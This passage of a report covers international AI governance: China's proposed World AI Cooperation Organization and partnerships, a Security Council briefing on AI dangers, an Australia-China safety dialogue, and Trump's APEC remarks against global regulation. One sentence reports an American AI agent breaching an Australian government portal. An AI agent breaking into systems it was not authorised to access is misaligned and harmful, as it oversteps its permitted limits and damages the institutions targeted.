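China has also begun to build its own institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries share technology and coordinate their rules. He aimed the offer especially at developing countries, and it included no limits on frontier models. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times. The partnerships win China friends and customers but do little about loss of control, since most of these countries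 don't build frontier models. Guo Jiakun said after the September summit that China still wanted the UN to play the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

On 23 September, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every state, but a briefing has no legal force, and either the United States or China could veto any resolution that followed.

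Other countries have a stake in this and have started to make their own arrangements. An American AI agent had breached an Australian government portal, and in November Australia agreed with China to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to United Daily News. That agreement also commits neither side to any limit.

Trump rejected international rules in front of the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, as quoted by The Daily Jagran. Fox News reported the same day that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies. The two countries could then pursue safety in parallel, but each government would decide for itself how careful to be, and neither would have any assurance about the other.
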